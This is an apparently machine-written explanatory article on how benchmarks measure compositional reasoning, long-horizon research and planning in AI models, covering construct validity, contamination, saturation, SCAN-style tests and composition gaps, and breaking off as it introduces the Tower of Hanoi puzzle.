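# Benchmarks for compositional reasoning, long-horizon research and strategic planning in AI models

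## What these benchmarks claim to measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Many now work as agents that act through software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and governments treat the scores as evidence of what the model can do.

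That works well enough for a narrow skill such as adding two numbers, but it is much harder for compositional generalisation, long-horizon research and strategic planning.

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts already learned separately. A cook who has poached eggs and peeled pears, for example, can poach a pear without being taught. Long-horizon research takes many dependent steps over hours or weeks. Someone trying to find out why a cellar floods might keep notes through several storms, clear the gutters, find that water still comes in, and start again with the drains. A wrong note early on can waste a month's work. Strategic planning means choosing a course of action while outcomes or opponents are uncertain. An ice-cream seller does this when ordering stock on Thursday for the weekend, without knowing the weather or a rival's prices.

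Psychologists call an ability such as compositional reasoning or strategic planning a construct, to distinguish it from the score on any particular test of it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because a benchmark measures something abstract, and only indirectly. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Much of the argument about what AI models can and cannot do is about construct validity, though often the people arguing never use the term.

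### The parts of a benchmark

The items are the individual questions or tasks, and the scoring rule turns each response into a number. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives a very small example in which the item is the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 with the next number missing. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0, any other answer as an error of 1, and the overall score is the average across items. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks real benchmarks down in much the same way. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the items are the problems, the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer, and the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning.

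A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that runs the model on the benchmark's items and controls which tools and memory the model has and what it sees at each step. The harness often also limits the length of the output, counted in tokens, which are units of text about the size of a word or part of one. This limit matters most for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, because they can reach the limit before they give an answer.

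A human baseline is the human performance against which a model's score is compared. It depends on who took the test and under what conditions, and published reports give little detail about either. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle both images and text. Of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the humans. The limit matters because ten minutes and an afternoon produce very different baselines for the same puzzle. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support the common claim of "super-human" performance.

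### From a score to a claim about the world

Suppose a model solves 80 of the 100 delivery-routing puzzles in a benchmark. Concluding from this that the model could run a depot's dispatch desk takes three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

The step from these 100 puzzles to all puzzles of the same kind is statistical. If the puzzles are a random sample, the standard error of a success rate $s$ over $n$ items is

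$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

which comes to 0.04 here, so the model's rate on puzzles of this kind probably lies between about 72% and 88%. Samples are often not random, though. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Examiners pick numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score on those questions would not predict performance on large numbers.

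Inferring planning ability from success on routing puzzles requires a claim about what the successes have in common. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", an invented word that covers emeralds examined before a certain future date if they are green and emeralds examined later if they are blue. Both words fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds examined after that date. In the same way, 80 correct answers to routing puzzles fit the descriptions "can plan", "can plan routes" and "recognises the kind of routing puzzle that appears in textbooks". Puzzles of a different kind might settle which description is right, but more puzzles from the same generator will not.

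At the last step, the claim no longer rests on a test result. Reynolds cites vendors of AI legal research tools, who advertised their products as free of hallucination (invented facts or sources) based on how the tools were built. A later preregistered evaluation found that the tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Educational testers have long used chains of this sort to reason about tests. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for test designers, matches kinds of evidence to the links. A sampling plan and enough items support the step to the whole test domain, and an authentic context supports the step to real life. Reynolds adds that two studies may each be sound and still not connect. For example, a benchmark study may test a bare model on questions with the source text supplied, while a law firm's study tests a product with a search tool and a lawyer who checks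 the output. Both concern "legal reasoning", but the firm's study does not depend on the benchmark. Reynolds does not present this as a flaw in earlier validity theory, which can account for this problem. In AI, however, different organisations tend to supply different links, and often nobody checks the whole chain.

### Three accounts of construct validity

The step from items to ability has been disputed the longest. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss constructs that have no direct measure, such as "ability to plan experiments". They argue that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of lawlike relations that tie it to other constructs and to observable things. They illustrate this with an imaginary test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear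 that they have failed a psychology exam, and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness. A test of academic ambition could produce the same correlations, but its scores should also be related to social class and career aims. The scores turn out to be unrelated to either, which makes the ambition interpretation less plausible.

The psychologist Samuel Messick moved attention from the test to what people infer from it. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as a property of what scores mean and the actions people base on them, so the same test can support one interpretation and fail to support another. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) stresses that validity is also a matter of degree and shifts as new findings come in. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure for writing out the intended interpretation as an argument,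 inference by inference, and looking for evidence for each inference. The delivery-depot chain above is in Kane's style.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought validity theory had become too complicated. They proposed that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury.

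Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account best suits claims about the capabilities of language models. The causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and research into mechanisms inside models has mostly found them for narrow behaviours, such as addition. In Freiesleben's view, Messick and Kane's argument-based approach can be used to examine what people may infer from a score but, unlike Cronbach and Meehl's network, gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

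The proposal has four stages. Researchers first write down how they expect the ability being tested to relate to other abilities. For reasoning, Freiesleben takes these relations from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning correlates with working memory. Researchers then build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing sequences or completing syllogisms, and combine the results into a reasoning score. Next, they test many models to see whether the scores behave as expected, for example by rising with working memory and being unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the scores don't, either the benchmark or the theory has to change. Researchers can't tell which from the data alone, but Freiesleben thinks they should usually doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature than the theory.

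One objection is that the map describes people. Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may differ, but defends the human one as a starting point because readers will understand "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. A more practical worry, which Schimmack raises in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, is that few psychologists ever did what Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown. Freiesleben's partial reply is that running the same model on dozens of benchmarks is much easier than getting the same people to sit dozens of tests. Some researchers have begun to use statistical models of many benchmarks at once, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also recommends.

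Reynolds replies to Freiesleben that even a well-supported claim about reasoning does not establish how a model will perform in the workplace, because the relation may not hold once a company builds the model into a product, and lawyers may not catch its mistakes. That seems right, and it makes the two proposals complementary. The network addresses the inference from solving puzzles to planning ability, while the argument-based approach addresses the inference from planning ability to performance at the depot.

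### How benchmark designers have done in practice

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark designers attend to any of this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 papers, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each. When two reviewers answered the questions for the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

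Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8% concerned contested ideas with several possible meanings or no clear one. In the appendix's raw counts, however, contested ideas slightly outnumber widely agreed ones (225 to 203), so the share can only be given as about half. Reasoning was a common target (18.5% of benchmarks). Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items solely from readily available data. Exact matching was at least part of the scoring in 81.3%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and about a third (32.4%) compared models with people.

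The review does not show that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, although *The Benchmark Trap* interprets its results that way. A paper that omits a justification may still describe a good test, and Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though less clearly so for "logical reasoning". The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including several of the best-known tests of agents.

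Their eight recommendations cover a benchmark's design and the claims based on it. Designers should define the construct and measure its components separately, exclude unrelated demands such as awkward answer formats, choose a sample of items that represents the whole task, and explain what the benchmark inherits from any older data it reuses. They should also plan for models having seen the items, report statistical uncertainty, study the models' errors, and justify in writing the link between the test and the ability. Each recommendation comes with a checklist, and the paper suggests that designers publish their answers, including reasons for anything they skipped.

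### Rival explanations of a low score

Studying errors matters because failing a task is weaker evidence of inability than it appears. Cronbach and Meehl observed that if many students who fail a mathematics test have misread the questions, a low score is no longer a reliable sign of poor mathematical ability. Messick uses the term construct-irrelevant difficulty for cases where something unrelated to the ability being tested makes the task harder and lowers the score. A low score on a test of composition, research or planning has six competing explanations, and for each there is an experiment that could help to identify it.

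- The ability is missing. Vary the one demand that needs the ability and hold everything else still, for instance by making puzzles that require looking further ahead while the rules, the wording and the length of the answer stay the same. A score that falls with look-ahead alone, and does so again in a puzzle with a different surface, is good evidence of a real gap.
- The items or the scoring are faulty. A puzzle may have no solution, or the scorer may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Have experts, or a program that can prove whether a solution exists, work through the failed items independently, then rescore.
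- The harness or an output limit gets in the way. Rerun the same items with a larger output allowance and a second try after any formatting error. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks required structured answers such as JSON, a data format for computers, which can be a challenge in its own right.
- Small errors accumulate. If each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, that is about 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500. To check, start the model from correct intermediate positions, measure $p$ there, and compare $p^n$ with the actual success rate. A close match means that compounding slips are enough to explain the failure. An actual rate far below $p^n$ suggests that the model gets worse as the task goes on.
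- The model stops early or misreads its situation. It may think that it has finished, or that the rules forbid something they allow. Read the transcripts to find where runs end, then repeat them with the goal and the remaining time stated at every step.
- The effort allowed was too small. Run the test at several budgets of tokens, time or attempts and plot the scores. If the curve is still climbing at the largest budget, the low score is partly a fact about the budget. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment of this type, in which repeated trials revealed that the models could do the tasks but rarely did.

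The explanations overlap, so one experiment will seldom be decisive. For example, a bigger budget also gives a model room to check its work, so it may fix accumulated errors even if no one tested for them. Missing ability is the hardest of the six to establish, because much of the case for it depends on ruling out the other five.

### High scores, contamination and saturation

A high score can mislead for the opposite reasons. Messick uses the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for cases where clues in the format give the answer away or the material is already familiar, as when a musician is tested on sight-reading with a piece they have practised for years. A lenient scoring rule or a harness that does the difficult part of the task has the same effect. A narrow test can also overstate a model's ability if it leaves out the parts the model lacks.

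Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items or their answers before or during the test. It can happen without developers intending it, because language models train on so much text that published questions easily end up in the training data, and an agent with a browser may find the answers during a test. Bean and colleagues also describe a slower form, in which researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others, until the field's methods are fitted to the test. The standard check is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty. When researchers did this for GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, probably because of contamination.

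Preparing for a test can be legitimate. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction about coaching: if it improves a pupil's work in school as well as the test score, the test measures something real, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. For a model trained on thousands of routing puzzles, the equivalent check is whether it also improves at planning problems that do not look like routing.

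A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1 - s_5$, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is near 1 when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of 60 text benchmarks showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed more of it. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but this is weak evidence because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

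The count of 29 depends on how the index treats benchmark size. The index uses the square root of the number of items so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. For a benchmark of 400 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, this gives an index of 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. Using all 400 items gives 0.05, which they class as low. When they compared the two methods, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class. The paper's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of how many are saturated.

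The index can also be high when every leading model does badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and warn against treating the task as solved. Stagnation doesn't prove a lasting limit either, because a new kind of model or harness can widen the gaps between scores again. Low scores can also rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

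## Recombining known parts in SCAN and later tests

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks only learn associations, and so lack people's ability to recombine what they have learned. A person who learns the made-up verb "to dax", for example, immediately understands "dax twice". Results over the next three decades were mixed. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) then introduced a benchmark simple enough to test for this ability directly.

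The benchmark, SCAN, consists of commands in simplified English, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. It uses 13 words and six actions, and its 20,910 commands are all that its grammar allows. One of them is "jump opposite left after walk around left". To "walk around left" is to turn left and walk, four times over. To "jump opposite left" is to turn left twice and then jump. "After" means that the second half of the command comes first, so the correct answer is:

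LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, write the property that makes this possible as

$$[e_1 \circ e_2] = [e_1] \bullet [e_2]$$

The brackets stand for the meaning of an expression (here, its actions), $\circ$ joins two expressions, and $\bullet$ joins their meanings. For "after", $\bullet$ is the rule "do the second part, then the first". The rule doesn't depend on what the parts are, so a learner who has picked it up from walking and running can apply it to jumping.

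Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When they instead trained networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the 3,920 that need more, the best network got 20.8% right. In the split closest to the "dax" example, the training set contained every command without "jump", plus "jump" on its own, and the test set contained all the longer commands with "jump". The networks did very poorly on this split too, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019).

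Lake and Baroni also checked whether their networks failed on long commands only because they stopped too early. They told each network how many actions the answer should have. Accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the network that had done best on long commands, so early stopping explained a good part of its failure. For the network that had done best across all the experiments, accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%.

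The "jump" split soon drew objections. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks fail because they memorise biases that are present in the training set. In that set "jump" never takes a modifier, so the rule that "jump" always stands alone fits the data. People would reject that rule, but they already know how English verbs behave. In a follow-up, Lake and Baroni, working with Loula, withheld combinations such as "jump around right" after the network had seen each of the words in other combinations. They found more evidence of systematic generalisation than before but kept their conclusion.

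### Keeping the parts alike in COGS and CFQ

Two later benchmarks replaced commands with more ordinary language. One of them, COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, asks a model to turn English sentences into logical formulas. An and Du report that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds and 16–35% on sentences that combined known parts in new ways.

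In CFQ, by Keysers and colleagues (2019), models write database queries instead. Its main contribution was a way to split the data into training and test sets. A low score is hard to interpret when the test set differs from the training set in several ways at once, for example by using rarer words as well as new combinations. Keysers and colleagues therefore measured atom divergence, the difference in how often individual parts occur in the two sets, and compound divergence, the difference in how often combinations of those parts occur. They looked for splits with as little atom divergence and as much compound divergence as possible. For the cook from the previous section, training might cover poached eggs and roasted pears, while the test covers poached pears and roasted eggs. Every ingredient and method is as common in the test as in training, so unfamiliar parts can't explain a failure.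 Accuracy fell strongly as compound divergence rose.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a neural network could match people's systematicity if they trained it specifically on compositional skills. So the failures on SCAN reflected gaps in training on ordinary examples rather than a limit on neural networks as such.

### Multiplication as a computation graph

By 2023, researchers were asking this question about large language models. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represented each task as a computation graph, whose nodes are values and whose arrows show which values feed into which operations. For 7 × 49, one branch multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, which splits into the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Another multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28. Adding the carry to 28 joins the branches and gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The longest path through the graph shows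 how many steps depend on one another in sequence, which let the researchers measure how much harder one problem was than another.

Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. On multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the graphs of steps needed to solve the problems grew. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect on the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step. Training far past the point where training scores levelled off, at a cost of $50,000 for one of the runs, made no difference.

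Dziri and colleagues' explanation was that the models match fragments of computation seen in training and string them together, without learning the general procedure. Some partial successes fit this explanation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can often get it right without doing the full multiplication, and the models did learn this shortcut. The researchers also argued that errors in early steps spread to later ones, a problem that comes up again with the Tower of Hanoi.

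The numbers come from models that are now several generations old. The broader claim about transformers also rests partly on one training method, imitation of worked examples. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for correct final answers. Imitation again worked well on problems of familiar size but much worse on larger ones, while reinforcement learning generalized better to larger problems. Some of the failures that *Faith and Fate* attributed to the architecture may therefore be due to the training method.

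### What counts as an unseen combination

Lake and Baroni trained their networks only on SCAN, so they knew exactly which combinations were new. Nobody knows this for a model trained on much of the web. A researcher can leave a combination out of the examples in the prompt, but it may already have appeared in the model's training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*.

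Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by showing a model all 16 four-letter strings in a small invented language, each paired with a four-by-four grid of dots and stars, and asking it for a program that produces the grids. Each letter controls four cells. A program that uses this rule needs a table of only 40 entries, while one that lists every case needs 320. The benchmark scores models on where their programs fall between those extremes, with deductions for errors. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 out of 100 when each letter controlled one row, but 0.7 when each controlled four scattered cells. Its programs for the scattered cells made almost no errors but mostly listed the cases. Scattered cells also make the pattern harder to spot, so the low score is not purely about composition. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

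Even a complete record of the training data would not be enough to determine which test items are new. Suppose a model has learned to reverse a list and to sort one in ascending order. The sequence "reverse, reverse, sort" may never have appeared in training, but the two reversals cancel out, so a model can get it right by only sorting, without composing anything. "Sort, reverse" is a fairer test of composition because it gives descending order, which neither learned function does alone.

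Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call two sequences of operations composition equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs. They trained small transformers on 80% of the possible sequences of a given length, from two to six operations, and tested them on the rest. "Direct" models learned to give only the final output, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write out each intermediate result.

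In one set of experiments, the operations were six random lookup tables that replace each letter with another. Different sequences of these tables are almost never equivalent. Direct models scored 0% on new sequences, even with just two operations. Adding an operation that does nothing made many sequences equivalent and raised the direct models' scores to nearly perfect. Step-by-step models scored nearly perfectly with or without that operation.

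A more varied set of functions included sorting, picking out vowels and finding the most frequent letter. Direct models scored 4% when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, and 70% when all of them were. But this result depends on counting two sequences as equivalent if their outputs match on at least 1% of inputs. With a cut-off of 95%, the scores were 84% and 91%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the 84% to equivalences that the higher cut-off misses, but two sequences that agree on a third of inputs are hardly the same function. It seems safer to say that the models relied on full or partial resemblance to functions they knew. The lookup tables are stronger evidence that direct models failed on functions that were really new.

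Their other factor, module coverage, concerns where the operations appear. If "reverse" never came first in training, or never came straight after "sort", a test sequence that puts it there will be harder, even though both operations are familiar. They measure the mismatch in positions as

$$D_{pos} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{KL}\left(P_{test}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{train}(T_j)\right)$$

where $k$ is the length of the sequence, $T_j$ is the operation in position $j$, and $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Accuracy fell steadily as this number rose, for step-by-step models as well as direct ones. SCAN's "jump" split is an extreme case of poor coverage in this sense.

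The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, on predicting the output of short programs from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Extra training on other programs that compute the same functions raised accuracy substantially, while training on programs for different functions barely helped. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this, so the model was not just linking names to answers. (Obfuscated planning tests use the same kind of renaming.)

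Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as new only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. This definition is better than counting any unfamiliar string of words as new, but it is even harder to apply to a model trained on the web, because someone would have to search the training data for every other way of computing the same function.

### Computing a composition gap

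A low score on combined tasks means little without knowing what the parts predict. Suppose a model sorts lists correctly 90% of the time and reverses them correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it should manage both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The composition gap is the shortfall below that prediction:

$$G = P_A P_B - C_{AB}$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the success rates on each skill alone, and $C_{AB}$ is the rate on both together. A model that scores 81% on the combined tasks has no gap, though it fails almost one in five. A model that scores 60% has a gap of 21 points, and only those 21 points need further explanation.

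Errors may not be independent, but for two skills at 90% this changes the combined rate little. The rate is 80% if the errors never coincide and could reach 90% if the same inputs defeat both skills. A true rate below 80% means that combining the skills has made at least one of them worse, provided the second skill was measured on the kind of input that the first one produces. A test of 100 items has a standard error of about 4 points, so an observed 77% would not establish that the true rate is below 80%.

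Three studies from 2026 allow this calculation. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses soft prompts, which are small blocks of learned numbers placed in front of a model's input while the model stays fixed. Each block teaches one skill. One shifts digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swaps neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. Other blocks teach edits to a record's name or total. The study compares putting two blocks in front of one input with running the model twice, applying one skill per run and using the first output as the second input.

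*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) tests agents on web tasks that combine three to eight familiar components, with 100 tasks for each number of components. It also presents a method that builds simpler environments for the agent at test time.

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) study a harness called a Recursive Language Model. It keeps a long input outside the model and lets the model write code that passes small pieces to fresh model calls. This is meant to give each call a familiar kind of problem, even when the whole task is new. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short tasks only and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Its results on long tasks closely followed its results on short ones only when it used the harness.

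They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model, RLM-27B, on synthetic tasks designed for this harness, which raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 46.1 to 58.5. To test composition, they chained together random sets of four tasks, drawn from 87 that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time, so that each correct answer unlocked the next task. Further training then taught the model to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the harness.

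| Combined task | Predicted from the parts | Observed | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two record edits, three Qwen2.5 models (*When Skills Fail to Compose*) | at least 81% | 1.1–7.6% | 99–100% with two calls |
| Eight web components, Qwen3-8B (*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*) | 65% | 19% | 61% with the added method |
| Eight web components, GPT-4o-mini (same study) | 92% | 46% | 88% with the added method |
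| Four chained tasks, RLM-27B (Zhang and colleagues) | 90% | 55.2% | 77.5% with recursion training |

The predictions apply the product rule to each study's own figures. The record edits include only pairs in which the model performed each skill correctly at least 90% of the time. For the web tasks, the calculation assumes that all components are equally hard and extrapolates from the score on three components to eight, which for Qwen3-8B gives $0.85^{8/3} \approx 0.65$. For the chained tasks, the prediction is $0.975^4 \approx 0.90$. This is slightly too high because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that the model had already solved, but the chain also allowed two attempts at each task, which should have helped the model.

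All four gaps are far too large to come from accumulated slips. They also shrink considerably when the setup changes. With the added method, both web agents come within sampling error of the prediction. But merely suggesting recursion to RLM-27B lowered its score from 55.2% to 47.2%, so the harness helped only once the model had learned to use it recursively.

The soft prompts are the most artificial case. Leaving 20 empty positions between a digit skill and its input disabled 63 of 66 skills that otherwise worked well. Some of the failure may therefore come from where the blocks are placed.

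Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the same term differently in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, a study of mathematics problems. They had a strong model break 354 problems into intermediate steps, then tested six models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on each step alone and on the full problem. The models tried the full problem with no help, with the list of steps, and with the list plus the answers to the steps. They recorded a composition gap when a model solved every step at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, with or without help. This happened on 33–48% of problems, depending on the model. After a review by another language model removed apparent grading errors, the range was 24–37%.

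Those shares describe a selected set, since the researchers kept only problems that one model had failed as a whole but solved in pieces. They also never tested the final step alone, because its answer is the answer to the problem. A failure could therefore mean that the model lacks the skill for the last step, rather than the ability to combine steps. The researchers went back to 18 problems they had judged to be real failures of composition and gave a different 8-billion-parameter model all the intermediate answers. It solved 16 of them at least once, and five of the 18 turned out to have faulty reference answers. One problem still looks like a real failure of composition. One model solved both steps in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times even when given both answers. Another model solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help.

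### Sharing a prompt and training on combinations

Unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several into one prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points with ten questions at once. Smaller models lost more. The prompts were not too long for the models, and accuracy did not fall on questions that need little reasoning.

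What changed was the amount of reasoning. If $T(k)$ is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a question when $k$ questions share the prompt, then roughly

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{m}$$

with a median $m$ of −0.54 across the open models and datasets. With ten questions, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy questions survive the cut, and those that need long reasoning often do not. Li and colleagues got a similar pattern in one small model by cutting its reasoning short themselves, which supports the idea that the lost reasoning causes the errors. Their questions are independent of each other, however, so this is evidence about dividing effort, and only indirectly about feeding one result into the next.

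He et al. asked whether practising skills separately prepares a model to combine them. In their array task, a single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], giving [1, 2, 4, 3] (positions count from 0). A combined problem might then delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3]. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on single operations and another on combined ones, for the same number of steps. Both copies trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30.

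Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but carried over poorly to combinations, while training on combinations improved both. The difference was largest when a task split into branches whose results had to be merged later. In that case, both copies of the model were nearly perfect on the single operations, but the copy trained on single operations scored almost zero on the combined task. A pilot with requests that need several software tools showed the same pattern. However, the same number of training steps does not give both copies the same amount of practice, since every combined problem contains several operations.

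Their theory gives a bound on the probability of failing a combined task:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T \, \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate on single operations, and $C_T$ measures how badly the single-operation training covers the situations that arise during a task of $T$ steps. At best, $C_T$ equals $T$, and a model with a 1% error rate then fails a 30-step task at most 30% of the time. If situations from the middle of a task are rare in training, $C_T$ grows and the guarantee weakens. If they never occur, as can happen when branches merge, even a zero error rate on single operations doesn't guarantee any success on the full task.

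### Missing ability, thin coverage or too little computation

Extra steps and better-chosen practice helped greatly in these experiments, which suggests that language models don't simply lack the ability to compose. Small transformers went from 0% to nearly perfect accuracy on new sequences of lookup tables when they wrote out the intermediate results, and accuracy on the record edits rose from under 8% to at least 99% with a second call. Too little computation is a natural explanation for both initial failures. But writing out a result or making a second call also gives the model an explicit intermediate answer to work from, and neither experiment separates this effect from that of extra computation.

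Other results suggest that performance depends on what the training examples cover. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, digit skills combined almost perfectly with operations that the model had seen alongside them in training. The study also trained skills alongside particular partner operations, and these pairs reached median scores of 98.0% and 95.3% on two models. Replacing the partners with separately trained versions of the same operations, each at least 90% accurate alone, reduced the scores to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though the amount of computation was the same. An and Du, working with small transformers on SCAN-like commands, likewise found that the range of training examples mattered, while adding layers made little difference.

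A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that this concedes the point, because people don't have to practise "dax twice" to understand it. This answer has some force for the small models, which often learned patterns that were tied to particular word pairings or positions and were narrower than a general rule. But the comparison with people needs care, because a person who meets "dax" has already used thousands of other verbs, and Lake and Baroni doubted that people could follow very long action sequences.

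In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) offers a compromise. Chang accepts that language models are stores of patterns but thinks they lack a layer on top to select patterns, check the results and track progress. The gains from harnesses fit this view, but the reinforcement learning results fit it less well. Chang holds that further training cannot supply such a layer, yet in He and colleagues' study further training improved combination without an added layer.

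Of the three explanations, a fixed inability has the least support, while coverage and computation each account for large, measured failures. It is less clear how far this holds for the strongest models, because most of the controlled experiments used models small enough to train and examine internally, and Claude Opus 5 appears only in the study of unrelated questions sharing a prompt.

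## Tower of Hanoi and the reported collapse of reasoning

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed completely once simple puzzles became long enough. Critics of language models took this as evidence that the models cannot really reason, while others blamed the test. Since then, researchers have rerun parts of the study, removed its faulty items and measured errors move by move.

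### Four puzzles that can grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* because they distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggests that the older questions had leaked into training data. Puzzles also let researchers raise the difficulty without changing the rules.

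In the Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks start on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the top $n-1$ disks to the second peg, then the largest disk to the third, and then the $n-1$ disks on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

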